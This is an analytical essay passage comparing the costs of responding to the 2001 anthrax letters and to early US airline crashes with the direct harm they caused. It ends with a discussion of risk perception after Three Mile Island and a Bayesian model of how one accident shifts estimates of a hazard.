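California Healthline's *Polls Offer Conflicting Numbers on Cipro Demand* reported a market-research survey in which about 70 percent of primary care doctors had been asked about anthrax within a few weeks. Most doctors can be asked even if only a small share of patients ask. If one patient in 200 does, a doctor who sees 300 patients has a 78 percent chance of being asked at least once (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰).

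Officials also gave many people antibiotics and soon told them to stop. After the Daschle letter, about 5,000 people on Capitol Hill asked for a nasal swab, on top of 340 staff and visitors who might have breathed in spores. The swabs indicated exposure in 28 people. According to the National Research Council's *Reopening Public Facilities After a Biological Attack* (2005), everyone who had a swab received antibiotics until the result came back. Around the affected sites, 32,000 people began antibiotics, and health authorities advised about 10,000 to take them for at least 60 days. Precautionary treatment like that on Capitol Hill probably explains much of the difference. Relias Media's *Side effects undermine anthrax drug adherence* reported that more than half of those on the long course had stopped taking the drugs by day 30.

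### Years of closure

The $320 million estimate for decontamination comes from a 2012 study by the same two researchers. According to CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2012), from an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, they listed the affected buildings, worked out what each type had needed, and included the cost of sampling and relocating workers. The estimate may leave some buildings out. CIDRAP reports that 26 buildings were tested and seven decontaminated, which are also the National Research Council's figures for Capitol Hill alone. *Anthrax Sampling and Decontamination*, by Price, Hamachi and colleagues (2008), lists 11 decontaminated buildings and omits the large postal center at Trenton, New Jersey.

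Most of the money went to the two most contaminated postal centers. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) puts the cost for Brentwood, in Washington, at $130 million. The National Research Council reports about $200 million for Brentwood and Trenton together, but says this is probably too low.

| Building | Closed | Usable again | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
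| Hart Senate Office Building | October 17, 2001 | January 22, 2002 | about $20 million |
| Trenton postal center | October 18, 2001 | expected in February 2005 | about $70 million |
| Brentwood postal center | October 21, 2001 | December 22, 2003 | $130 million |
| American Media building | October 7, 2001 | declared clean in July 2004 | under $5 million |

Price and colleagues warn against comparing the cost of cleaning the Hart Building with that of the American Media building, because the American Media figure seems to cover only the decontamination itself. The Hart Building looks extraordinarily expensive in that comparison, since most of its $20 million went on one suite of 3,000 square feet, while the American Media building has 70,000 square feet. But the gas and its use were a small part of the Hart Building total. Workers there also had to map the contamination, sort the contents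 of the offices, treat important items one by one and build barriers to keep the gas out of neighboring rooms.

Some of the expense was avoidable. Crews on Capitol Hill had inaccurate floor plans and no agreed way of taking samples, and they had to decontaminate some places more than once. They also kept sampling areas they already knew were heavily contaminated, though the results could not change any decision. GAO's *Capitol Hill Anthrax Incident* (2003) notes that the estimated clean-up cost rose steadily as the work went on.

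At three other contaminated postal centers, in Florida, New York and Connecticut, the Postal Service sealed off and cleaned only the affected areas while work continued in the rest of each building. No postal worker at these centers caught anthrax.

### How clean is safe enough?

A clearance standard is the test that a place must pass before people may use it again. Regulators can often base the standard on a dose they consider safe, but nobody knows a safe dose for anthrax. Scientists had thought that it took 8,000 to 10,000 spores, on average, to infect someone. Two of the women who died in 2001 had no known contact with a contaminated letter, and Price and colleagues think they may have breathed in fewer than 100 spores.

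The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required that no sample taken after a clean-up grow any anthrax. Nobody can prove that a building has no spores, and test results depend on how thoroughly people look. A crew that took only a few samples with poor wipes could easily meet the EPA's standard. At the postal center in Wallingford, Connecticut, testers first used dry wipes and found nothing. They needed four attempts, the last two with wet wipes and vacuums, to discover that the sorting machines were contaminated, one of them heavily. At a State Department mail facility in Virginia, testers needed five rounds to find what Price and colleagues call rather heavy contamination.

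Price and colleagues calculated how many samples it would take to be confident of detecting contamination. They started with an acceptable risk of infection per hour spent in the building. From this they estimated how many spores the air could contain, then how many could lie on the surfaces, and then the chance *p* that a single sample would detect that many. The chance that *n* samples all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99.9 percent sure of a detection, *n* has to be about 6.9 divided by *p*.

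In one example from Price and colleagues, the acceptable risk is one infection per 10 million hours. About 80 samples are then enough, because each has about an 8 percent chance of detecting contamination at the limit. If the acceptable risk is ten times lower and every other assumption is pessimistic, even a tenth of a spore per square meter is too much. A single sample would probably have less than a one in 1,000 chance of detecting so little, so the building would need at least 6,900 samples. Estimates of how many spores get from surfaces into the air, and of how likely a given dose is to cause illness, are each uncertain by a factor of 100 or more. Price and colleagues say that being cautious at every step leads to "infeasible or even ludicrous decisions".

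Preventing each further infection also costs more as the limit on risk tightens. Suppose that 1,000 people each spend 2,000 hours a year in a building, and that *p* falls in proportion to the density of spores. Tightening the limit from one infection per 10 million hours to one per 100 million takes 720 more samples and prevents 0.18 infections a year. Tightening it tenfold again takes another 7,200 samples and prevents a further 0.018 infections a year. The second step therefore takes a hundred times as many samples per infection prevented, not counting any extra cleaning.

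The strict standard was easy to justify for Daschle's suite. HealthDay's *Study Backs Massive Anthrax Cleanup in D.C* (2002) reported research showing that even light office activity stirred the spores back into the air. Price and colleagues cite measurements from the suite of roughly 100 airborne particles per cubic meter, and an office worker breathes about a cubic meter of air in two hours. They estimate the chance of infection from 100 spores at between one in 1,000 and one in ten.

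The case for decontaminating lightly contaminated buildings is weaker. Workers in goat-hair mills used to inhale several hundred anthrax particles per shift, yet they had only 13 reported cases of inhaled anthrax in the first half of the twentieth century. After spores escaped from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, no new cases appeared after the 43rd day, although the authorities cleaned only part of the area. Price and colleagues know of few if any people who have caught inhaled anthrax from spores that had settled inside a building.

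Simpson doubted that the United States needed a looser standard, because occupants would demand zero growth anyway and the price of achieving it had fallen. He compared $27 per square foot for the Hart Building with $4 by 2005. The $4 figure came from Sabre, which sells the treatment, and the $27 figure must be an average over far more floor space than Daschle's suite.

### What the letters caused and what September 11 caused

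The FBI estimated the total damage from the letters at about $1 billion, according to Government Executive. This is about three times the $320 million clean-up estimate, probably because it covers more. The National Research Council cites a similar sum, "almost $1 billion", for testing, remediation and prevention combined. Prevention would include equipment for mail centers that no contaminated letter reached. StrategyPage's *Terrorism* (2001) reported that the government had just paid $175 million for electron-beam equipment for the postal centers at greatest risk. Adding this to the clean-up estimate gives $495 million, which leaves about half of the $1 billion unexplained.

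The mail-treatment equipment and the detection systems that the Postal Service later installed at some of its centers resulted from the anthrax letters rather than the airplane hijackings, which gave no one a reason to sterilize mail.

Lost postal revenue is harder to attribute to the anthrax letters. That autumn, Fox News reported estimates of $3 billion to $7 billion or more for the Postal Service's damage and lost revenue. But the service was heading for a $1.68 billion deficit before September 11, and StrategyPage attributes another $300 million to damage to a post office near the World Trade Center and a sudden drop in mail. The estimates also came from the Postal Service, which was asking Congress for money.

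Spending on drug stockpiles also had more than one cause. Project BioShield, a federal program to buy drugs and vaccines against such attacks, received $5.6 billion. Government Executive recounts that many specialists were wondering about a biological attack in the days after September 11, before anyone knew of the letters, and the government already had a national stockpile of antibiotics. The program would probably have received some of the money because of September 11 even without the letters, but there is no good way to estimate how much. The calls and samples were not purely a reaction to the letters either, since the October 29 alert was about terrorism in general.

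### The response ratio

The five deaths come to $45.5 million at $9.1 million per life, the American value for 2012. Adding an assumed $1 million for each of the six people who survived inhaled anthrax and $50,000 for each skin case, but leaving out their medical bills, brings the direct harm to about $52 million. The table covers costs to American payers and is not adjusted for inflation. Its first three rows run roughly from October 2001 to the planned reopening of Trenton in 2005.

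| Response costs included | Total | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical spending and clean-up | $497 million | 9.6 |
| The same, plus mail-treatment equipment | $672 million | 13 |
| The FBI's estimate | about $1 billion | 19 |
| The FBI's estimate, plus all of Project BioShield | about $6.6 billion | 127 |

The first two rows are the easiest to defend, because nearly everything in them can be traced to the letters. They are probably too low, since they leave out lost trade and the time that state laboratories and police spent on powders. The dispute over antibiotics does not change the first ratio much, since halving the medical estimate would only lower it to 7.8. The last row assumes that the country would have bought none of BioShield's drugs without the letters, which is hard to believe.

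### The postal workers at Brentwood

Within nine hours of the letter to Senator Daschle being opened, medical staff had swabbed everyone in his suite and the one next door. The same letter had been sorted at the Brentwood mail center on October 11, and the center stayed open until October 21. Four of its workers developed inhalation anthrax, and two of them, Joseph Curseen and Thomas Morris, died.

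GAO found that the Postal Service had relied on the CDC, which thought the risk to postal workers was minimal. No postal workers had fallen ill in Florida or New York, the envelopes were sealed with tape, and scientists believed that too few spores could leak out to cause inhalation anthrax. The FBI later found that the pores in the paper were larger than some of the spores. Workers argued afterward that the danger should have been obvious, because sorting machines squeeze every letter and the Postal Service had long cleaned the machines with compressed air.

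In the days before the closure, the Postal Service asked for swabs and drugs for the Brentwood staff, but health officials said neither was necessary. That week, thousands of people on Capitol Hill were getting both on request. The Postal Service also arranged its own tests of the building, though the CDC saw no need for them. Two quick tests on October 18 were negative, and the postmaster general held a press conference inside Brentwood that day to reassure people. Other samples taken that day tested positive in the laboratory, but the results arrived on October 22, after the building had closed. A CDC official later told Congress that not knowing the limits of its knowledge was "the cardinal sin that resulted in deaths".

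Closing Brentwood on October 15 would have been too late to keep workers from inhaling spores on October 11. Antibiotics might still have saved the two men, because inhaled spores can lie dormant in the lungs before they cause disease, usually for less than two weeks but sometimes for months. At two pills a day and an assumed price of $1 per pill, a 60-day course for all 2,490 employees would have cost about $300,000. If both men had lived, direct harm would have been $18 million lower, and the response ratio would have risen from 9.6 to about 14.7.

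Nobody could have known in mid-October exactly which postal workers were in danger, and pills for all 800,000 would have cost $96 million at the same price. But the postmarks and bar codes on the Daschle letter showed that the Trenton and Brentwood centers had sorted it. Together they had about 3,450 employees, so giving pills only to them would have been cheap even if it had proved unnecessary.

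GAO concluded that when a health risk is uncertain and possibly fatal, agencies should choose the action that poses the least risk of harm to people. The Postal Service had already become quicker to act. In November 2003 it closed 11 facilities after a preliminary test at a Navy mail center suggested anthrax, without waiting for a laboratory to confirm the result.

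## Safety rules that followed early airline crashes

Unlike the clean-up after the anthrax letters, which took years but ended, a safety rule costs money every year it stays in force, as the nuclear regulations after Three Mile Island and the airport checks after September 11 still do. It can also prevent deaths in later accidents wherever it applies. Because the response ratio of such a rule rises with every year counted, a more useful measure is the number of later deaths the rule would have to prevent to repay its cost.

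Three American airline crashes, in 1931, 1935 and 1956, are known for forcing the government to make flying safe. They are a fair test of whether regulation is worth its cost and whether only a new kind of accident brings it about.

### Knute Rockne's plane

On March 31, 1931, a TWA airliner, a Fokker F-10A, lost part of a wing in flight and crashed near Bazaar, Kansas, killing all eight people aboard. One of them was Knute Rockne, Notre Dame's football coach and a national hero. The wing was made of laminated wood, and investigators concluded that moisture had weakened the glue, according to Origins' *Aviation Disasters that Improved Safety*.

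On May 4, the Commerce Department's Aeronautics Branch, an ancestor of today's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), took the F-10A out of passenger service. Most of the planes eventually flew again, but according to the FAA's historical chronology, public distrust and costly inspections soon ended the type's use. Time's *Grounded*, from 1938, adds that the Fokker plant never recovered. The grounding may get too much of the blame. The country was in the Depression, and Ford stopped making its own all-metal, three-engined airliner in 1933, the year the Boeing 247, often considered the first modern airliner, entered service.

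The crash also helped end a policy of secrecy about accidents. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to make the causes of accidents public. Johnson (2000), in *The "Rock"*, recounts that the Branch released detailed reports at first but switched to half-yearly statistics after the industry protested.

Officials had a serious argument for withholding crash findings, which was that witnesses would speak more freely if lawyers could not use what they said. Senator Hiram Bingham described a fatal crash that nobody could explain until a friend of the dead pilot confided that the two of them had been drinking. However, the Secretary of Commerce admitted that his department had shown its findings to airlines but not to the victims' families. After another crash, in January 1930, a department official allowed airline employees to destroy the wreckage and explained that "we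 are trying to sell aviation to the public".

Johnson calls Rockne's death the "focusing event" that changed the policy. But the policy was already close to collapse, and the crash probably hastened a change that was coming anyway. In May 1930 the Senate had voted 42 to 23 to demand the cause of every accident since 1926, and that August the official in charge of the Branch said in a speech that its position was "rapidly becoming untenable". Congress did not require a statement of probable cause for every fatal accident until 1934.

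The FAA's chronology gives no cost for the grounding or the reports. The Branch's budget rose from $9.2 million to $10.4 million in the fiscal year after the crash, a smaller increase than in the year before. By fiscal 1934 the Depression had cut actual spending to $5.2 million.

### A senator in the fog

On May 6, 1935, a TWA Douglas DC-2 ran low on fuel while its pilot was looking for an airfield in fog, and it hit the ground near Atlanta, Missouri. The FAA records that five of the eight people aboard died, among them Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. (Origins puts 13 people on the plane.)

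The Bureau of Air Commerce, as the Branch was now called, blamed the weather forecast and misjudgments by the pilot and TWA's ground staff. A Senate committee under Royal Copeland blamed faulty navigation aids, which were the Bureau's responsibility. Neither investigator was neutral, because the Bureau had an interest in finding another cause and the senators were investigating the death of a colleague.

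The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 addressed the complaint about the Bureau fairly directly by giving accident investigation to a separate safety board. Two years later, a reorganization moved that work to the independent Civil Aeronautics Board, while the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA) ran the airways.

Much of the rest had little to do with Cutting's death. Wallin (2023), in *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*, writes that the airlines initiated the law, which came to control who could enter the industry, which routes they could fly and what fares they could charge. Senator Pat McCarran had introduced his first bill for an independent aviation commission in March 1934, and a federal commission had recommended such a body in January 1935, more than three months before the crash. According to Time's *Civil Aeronautics Authority*, these kinds of proposals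 made little headway for years, and the Post Office and the Commerce Department stood to lose power under them. More people had died by the time Congress acted. Time's *Crash of the Week* says five major crashes in December 1936 and January 1937 made "the grimmest two months in U.S. flying history".

The closest figure to an official cost comes from a July 1937 program that put $5 million into modernizing the airways and $2 million into extending them. The program came a year before the law and after several years of severe cuts, so some of the spending was overdue.

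Air traffic control began in the same period, and the FAA attributes it to crowded airways rather than a crash. Airlines opened the first control center at Newark in December 1935. The government took over that center and two others in July 1936, using $175,000 from Congress.

Americans kept flying after both crashes. Domestic airlines carried 1,042,042 passengers in 1936, their first year above a million. The government's standard table of accident rates, *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, starts in 1960, so it is harder to tell whether flying became safer in the 1930s.

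### Two airliners over the Grand Canyon

On the morning of June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart, on routes that would cross. The TWA plane was to cruise at 19,000 feet and the United plane at 21,000. The TWA captain later asked to climb to 21,000 feet, but controllers refused because the United plane would be in his way.

He then asked for "1,000 on top", a clearance that let him fly at any height at least 1,000 feet above the clouds as long as he watched for other planes himself. The controllers agreed and told him about the United flight, but didn't tell the United crew about him.

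Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon at about 10:31, killing all 128 people aboard. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* describes a last chance to prevent the accident. About 18 minutes earlier, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports that put both planes at 21,000 feet and due at the same line on the map at 10:31. He didn't warn them, and no rule required him to, because they had left controlled airspace.

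The Civil Aeronautics Board concluded that the two crews had spotted each other too late to steer clear, if at all. Among the possible reasons it listed were clouds, the limited view from the cockpits, the pilots' wish to show passengers the canyon, and a shortage of controllers and equipment. The CAA's head of air traffic control testified that he did not have the people and equipment to control every aircraft.

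Congress soon provided money for both. HistoryNet reports a five-year, $246 million plan to more than double the number of radio beacons and add 82 long-range radars. FAA (2022) records that the CAA's funds for airway facilities rose from $16 million in the fiscal year that ended on the day of the crash to $75 million in the next. In August 1958 President Eisenhower signed the law creating the Federal Aviation Agency, which later became the Federal Aviation Administration. The new agency took over the CAA's work, safety rulemaking, and control of the airspace that civilian and military planes shared.

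### How many deaths would the radar have to prevent?

Prices rose about 8.4-fold between 1956 and 2012, so $246 million in 1956 was worth about $2.1 billion in 2012. At the 2012 American value of $9.1 million per life, the loss from the 128 deaths was about $1.2 billion. The response ratio, excluding the aircraft, is about 1.8, compared with 9.6 for medical spending and clean-up after the anthrax letters. The plan would have repaid its cost by preventing about 230 deaths, fewer than two such collisions would cause.

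That calculation favors the plan because it applies a 2012 value of life to Americans in 1956, whose average real earnings were about a third as high. With each life valued at a third of $9.1 million, the ratio is about 5.3, and the plan would have needed to prevent about 680 deaths, as many as in five Grand Canyon collisions. The cost is also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Crash Set a New Course* gives $810 million as the cost of navigation equipment and radar, which would more than triple all these figures, though that sum may cover a longer period than the original five-year plan.

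The equipment also needed people to run it. Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* reports that Eisenhower's last budget, in January 1961, included $373 million for a year of the new agency's operations and $140 million for its capital spending on air traffic control. Together, these amounts were more than twice the cost of the whole $246 million plan.

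The crash does not account for all of this spending. The CAA's budget for fiscal 1957 was already $278 million, and the money went toward handling more flights as well as improving safety. Milner and Garonzik (1983) explain in *FAA's Silver Anniversary* that controllers without radar could not locate a plane to within five miles. They had to keep planes at the same altitude at least ten minutes apart, or 30 to 100 miles, and the faster the planes flew, the fewer the system could handle. Airlines were about to buy jets, and Boeing had more than $500 million in advance orders for its 707. The country would therefore have needed much of this equipment even if no airliners had collided.

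Passengers do not seem to have avoided flying after the collision. *The Fatality Rate* (The Press, 1960) printed the UN aviation body's worldwide figures for passenger deaths and deaths per 100 million passenger-miles. Dividing the deaths by the rate gives about 38 billion passenger-miles in 1955, 44 billion in 1956 and 51 billion in 1957. Traffic grew about 15 percent in the year after the collision, much the same as the year before. World totals could hide a brief dip in the United States, but not a collapse like the one in sales of spinach or of produce from Goiânia.

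### Was it the novelty?

Many mid-air collisions preceded the Grand Canyon crash. Time's *The Tragic Mid-Air Plane Crash That Changed the American Aviation Industry Forever* cites a count of 127 in the United States between 1948 and 1955, 30 of them involving commercial airliners. The FAA has published totals of both 65 and 80 for 1950 to 1955. All three counts work out to about one collision a month.

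The collision was new only in that it involved two large airliners, which none of the 80 earlier ones had. Even that did not surprise specialists. In February 1956, the director of the Flight Safety Foundation had said that "no greater evil could befall aviation" than such an accident. But Milner and Garonzik write that Congress and the public only now learned how primitive the control system was. So novelty may explain some of the alarm, but it can't explain why a detailed remedy was available within weeks.

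The crash's severity explains the response better. The 127 earlier collisions killed 226 people, fewer than two each on average, and the Grand Canyon collision alone killed more than half that number. Milner and Garonzik say the public had largely ignored the earlier ones because they involved small planes and few deaths.

But the size of the response did not follow the number of deaths. A collision at Arlington, Virginia, killed 55 people in 1949, and nothing on the scale of the 1956 plan followed. In January 1955 a collision near Cincinnati killed 15, and Milner and Garonzik treat it as one of the reasons Eisenhower ordered a new study of the airways. In May 1958 an airliner and a military jet collided over Maryland, killing 12, and members of Congress introduced the bill for the new agency the next day.

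The Maryland collision had such a quick effect because most of the planning was already done. The study that Eisenhower had ordered reported around the end of 1955 that the risk of collisions was critical. In February 1956 he appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, to find a remedy. A House subcommittee began hearings on the federal role in aviation five days before the Grand Canyon crash. Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957, and the administration hoped to have a bill ready by January 1959. A collision over Las Vegas that killed 49 people in April 1958 and the Maryland collision in May forced the administration to act sooner. Eisenhower signed the law in August, so the two accidents brought it forward by at least five months.

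A ready plan also needed funding. Engineers recommended new beacons and radars in 1948, and the Truman administration adopted their program in 1949, but the Korean War then held back the money, and Eisenhower's Commerce Department cut the CAA's budget further. The agency had as many staff in 1955 as in 1947, although passenger traffic had doubled since 1949. The Grand Canyon crash seems to have mattered most because it ended the resistance to spending. Less than a week after searchers recovered the last body, CAA officials went to the Senate with a list of equipment that experts had wanted for years.

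The fame of the victims explains the response to crashes in the 1930s better than novelty or severity does. A crash in California in January 1930 killed 16 people, twice as many as the crash that killed Knute Rockne, but it did not change the policy on accident reports. Senator Cutting's death mattered less because he was famous than because his colleagues had the power to investigate it.

The death of a famous person did not always lead to new rules, however. In August 1935 a crash in Alaska killed Will Rogers, one of the country's best-known entertainers, and the pilot Wiley Post. The FAA's chronology lists no new regulation as a result. Post was flying a hybrid aircraft he had fitted with pontoons, so there was no airline to discipline and no popular model to ground. Regulators could ground an airliner they suspected was unsafe. In January 1938 they grounded all eight of Northwest Airlines'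 new Lockheeds after one crashed in Montana, a day after the airline had done so itself.

The victims' fame and the severity of the crash both influenced which crashes got attention. The government's response depended more on the proposals it already had, at least in 1935 and 1956. The grounding of the Fokker is the clearest exception, because the wing defect was discovered after the crash.

### Rules, radar and better aircraft

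Flying became far safer after 1960. The rates below use the figures in *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*.

| Year | Fatal accidents | Deaths | Fatal accidents per 100 million aircraft-miles | Deaths per 100 million aircraft-miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 17 | 499 | 1.50 | 44.2 |
| 1965 | 9 | 261 | 0.59 | 17.0 |
| 1970 | 8 | 146 | 0.30 | 5.4 |
| 1975 | 3 | 124 | 0.12 | 5.0 |
| 1980 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
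| 1985 | 7 | 526 | 0.19 | 14.5 |

A single bad crash can account for most of a year's deaths, as the last two rows suggest, so ten-year averages are steadier. Milner and Garonzik report that fatal accidents fell from 0.5 per 100 million aircraft-miles in 1962–1971 to 0.2 in 1972–1981. They credit the FAA's automation and rules for much of the improvement, but they were writing in the FAA's staff magazine for the agency's 25th anniversary.

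Accidents were becoming rarer before the new rules. In the UN figures, fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown fell by about 26 percent from 1953 to 1956, and by another 13 percent from 1956 to 1959. The slower decline after the crash is weak evidence against the American program, because the figures cover the whole world and many of the radars had yet to be installed. But the decline before the crash shows that something else was already making flying safer.

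Comparing the years before and after the new agency was created does not isolate its effect, because jets arrived at the same time. Pan Am put the Boeing 707 into service on October 26, 1958, and the agency began operating 66 days later. Airlines then replaced complicated piston engines with jets while controllers were getting their radars.

Collisions are a better test of the 1956 plan, since its main purpose was to prevent them, but they continued. In December 1960, two airliners, again from TWA and United, collided over New York, killing 134 people. Collisions in 1967 and 1969 each killed more than 80. Without the New York collision, the 1960 death rate would have been about 32 per 100 million miles instead of 44, still six times the rate in 1970. Most of the improvement by 1970 must therefore have come from preventing other kinds of accident.

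This calculation probably underestimates the benefit of air traffic control. If the number of planes in the same airspace doubles, the number of pairs that could collide roughly quadruples. U.S. airlines flew 2.4 times as many miles in 1970 as in 1960, so without better control, collisions would probably have become much more common, though nobody can count how many radar prevented.

Rules and technology are also hard to credit separately because each depended on the other. Regulators ordered airlines to carry flight recorders in 1941 and again in 1947, but withdrew the first order because of wartime shortages and the second because nobody made a reliable recorder. They issued another order in August 1957, which lasted. In turn, the 1956 plan paid for the radars, so radar was part of the response to the crash rather than a separate explanation for the gains. Jet engines were arguably more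 independent of that response, although the FAA had to certify each new airliner before it could carry passengers.

The 1956 plan could have repaid its cost even if it caused only a small share of the fall in the death rate. At the 1960 death rate, about 1,190 people would have died in 1970 instead of 146. If the new beacons and radars accounted for a tenth of that difference, they prevented about 100 deaths a year. At that pace, they would have repaid the $246 million in a little over two years if each life is valued at $9.1 million, or in about seven years if each is valued at a third of that. Both periods would be longer if the cost included the controllers' wages, or if the comparison started from a less deadly year than 1960.

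## What a small accident reveals about future risk

The 1956 radar plan can be judged against 128 deaths, but nobody has proved that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed anyone. Kasperson and colleagues still thought that few accidents in American history had cost society as much. On March 28, a relief valve at the plant stuck open, operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

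The psychologists Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff made it their main case in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984). Analysts had proposed measuring an accident's social cost with formulas such as N^k, where N is the number of people killed. If k is 1, a hundred deaths in one accident count the same as a hundred deaths in separate accidents. If k is 1.5, a hundred deaths in one accident count as much as 1,000 separate deaths. Many analysts preferred a k above 1 because large disasters seem to upset people more.

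Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued that no function of the number of deaths, N, could adequately measure an accident's social cost. Three Mile Island caused no proven deaths, so a formula that raises N to a positive power gives it a social cost of zero. Their explanation was that people react to what an accident implies about future accidents, as well as to the harm it did. An incident's signal value is how much it changes the judged likelihood or severity of future incidents.

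The formula could still be useful as a rule for how officials ought to weigh deaths when they choose between two safety programs. Such a rule doesn't have to predict lawsuits or lost sales. As a forecast of what an accident will cost, though, it fails even when people do die. Slovic and Weber (2002), in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events*, cite the case of Tylenol, a painkiller. Seven people died after someone put cyanide in the capsules, and the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, lost more than $1 billion. At $9.1 million per life the deaths come to $64 million, so one company's loss was about 16 times the direct harm, even before adjusting the loss for inflation. (Some of its lost sales presumably went to other painkillers.)

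Slovic and Weber write that the anthrax letters cost even more than the Tylenol poisonings. Medical care and clean-up after the letters came to about $497 million, so the comparison holds only if the cost also includes much of the spending on prevention.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists have tried to find what determines the reaction to a hazard, if not the death toll, by asking people to rate long lists of hazards. Slovic and Weber reprint one such exercise, in which three groups of laypeople and a group of experts ranked 30 activities and technologies from the riskiest (1) to the least risky (30).

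| Hazard | Experts | Students | Members of a club | League of Women Voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Surgery | 5 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| X-rays | 7 | 17 | 24 | 22 |
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of annual deaths. The laypeople's rankings differed because laypeople consider more than deaths when they judge risk, not because they are ignorant of the death toll. When asked how many people a hazard kills each year, they give roughly the same answers as the technical studies.

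In a larger study, people rated 81 hazards on 15 characteristics, such as whether a hazard is voluntary, new or easy to control. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Factor analysis, which replaces groups of related ratings with a few underlying scales, captured most of the pattern with two scales. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that seem new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on dread, and chemical and DNA technologies scored particularly high on unfamiliarity. Slovic and Weber were certain that the anthrax attacks would score very high on both, though they knew of no study that had checked.

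Dread predicts how risky people think a hazard is, and how strictly they want the government to regulate it, better than unfamiliarity does. But an accident's signal value, the extent to which it serves as a warning that similar or worse ones might follow, seems to depend at least as much on unfamiliarity. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked 78 students to rate the signal value of an accident involving each of 30 hazards. Across the hazards, these ratings had a correlation of .58 with dread and .71 with unfamiliarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The two factors combined had a correlation of .92 with the ratings.

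The joint correlation of .92 is almost exactly what the two separate correlations would give if dread and unfamiliarity were unrelated to each other. In that case, its square would be the sum of their squares, and .58² + .71² is .84, whose square root is .92. So dread and unfamiliarity contribute separately, and together they account for about 85 percent of the differences in signal value among the 30 hazards.

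### What ratings by small groups can show

The same paper also reports what people chose when they played a regulator who had to choose between preventing large accidents and small ones. Fewer than 30 percent favored preventing the large accidents when they knew how many people would die. When the researchers left the number of deaths vague, about 43 percent did, still a minority. The first result is a problem for analysts who set k above 1, because people who thought large accidents disproportionately bad should have wanted to prevent those first. The second suggests that people dislike large accidents partly because it is unclear how bad they could get.

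In the other study, 21 women rated ten invented accidents, ranging from a partial reactor meltdown that killed one person to a meteorite that hit a stadium and killed 4,000. The number of deaths was a good predictor of how much suffering the women thought an accident would cause, but a poor predictor of how much it would worry them and how much effort they wanted to go into preventing another. However, the researchers had picked the accidents to contrast informative ones with uninformative ones, and the uninformative ones mostly killed more people. The study can therefore show that an accident with more deaths sometimes has less signal value, but not how often this happens.

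Twenty-one women are also too few to estimate what the public thinks. If 15 of them agreed on something, the share among all women like them could be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. The student study has a similar problem because it covered only 30 hazards. If we treat them as a random sample, the correlation with dread could plausibly be anywhere from .28 to .78, and the correlation with unfamiliarity from .47 to .85. These ranges overlap too much to conclude that unfamiliarity matters more. Correlations between group averages also tend to be higher than those for individuals, because averaging removes much of the disagreement among the students.

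A bigger limitation is that all of these numbers are judgments about imaginary accidents, and none of the raters had to cancel a trip, close a plant or pay for an inspection. A stronger test would be to collect ratings of dread and unfamiliarity for many hazards in advance, then compare them with the cost of responding to the accidents that later occur.

### One accident, two estimates

People can reasonably learn more from accidents with unfamiliar hazards than from accidents with familiar ones. Suppose two hazards each have an expected rate of 0.01 events a year, or one a century. The estimate for the first hazard, which is new, is little better than a guess, while the estimate for the second is based on a long record.

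Let λ be the unknown true number of events per year. A common way to describe uncertainty about such a rate is a gamma distribution, written Gamma(α, β), which gives each possible value of λ a weight proportional to λ^(α−1)e^(−βλ). Its average is α/β. α can be read as the number of events already seen, and β as the years of observation. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) uses this reading, in which the starting estimate deserves as much trust as a rate measured over β years.

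The estimated rate of the new hazard starts at Gamma(0.5, 50), as if people had seen half an event in 50 years. The estimated rate of the familiar hazard starts at Gamma(100, 10,000), as if they had seen 100 events in 10,000 years, which is possible if they add up the years of many plants. Both distributions average 0.01 events per year.

Suppose observers then see n events in T years. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the updated distribution is Gamma(α + n, β + T), and the updated estimate is (α + n)/(β + T). *Conjunction Data Messages for Space Collision Behave as a Poisson Process* (2023) applies the same rule to the warnings that satellite operators receive about possible collisions. After one event in ten years, the estimate becomes 1.5/60 for the new hazard and 101/10,010 for the familiar one.

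| | New hazard | Familiar hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate before, per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Range with a 95 percent chance of containing λ | 0.00001 to 0.05 | 0.008 to 0.012 |
| Estimate after one event in ten years | 0.025 | 0.0101 |
| Estimate after ten years without an event | 0.0083 | 0.0100 |

One accident makes the new hazard look two and a half times as dangerous but barely changes the estimate for the familiar one, because people knew less about the new hazard beforehand. The accident was about equally surprising in both cases, since the chance of seeing exactly one event in the decade was about 8 percent for the new hazard and 9 percent for the familiar one. This is the arithmetic behind Kasperson and colleagues' view that a small accident at a reactor or a DNA laboratory can alarm the country more than a deadly train wreck does.

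Suppose an event of either kind does $1 billion of damage on average, but by luck the first one does none. The expected loss from the new hazard still rises from $10 million a year to $25 million. Spending up to $15 million more a year on prevention could therefore be worthwhile if it removed the added risk, even though the direct harm was zero and the response ratio has no finite value. For the familiar hazard, the same reasoning supports spending less than $100,000 more a year.

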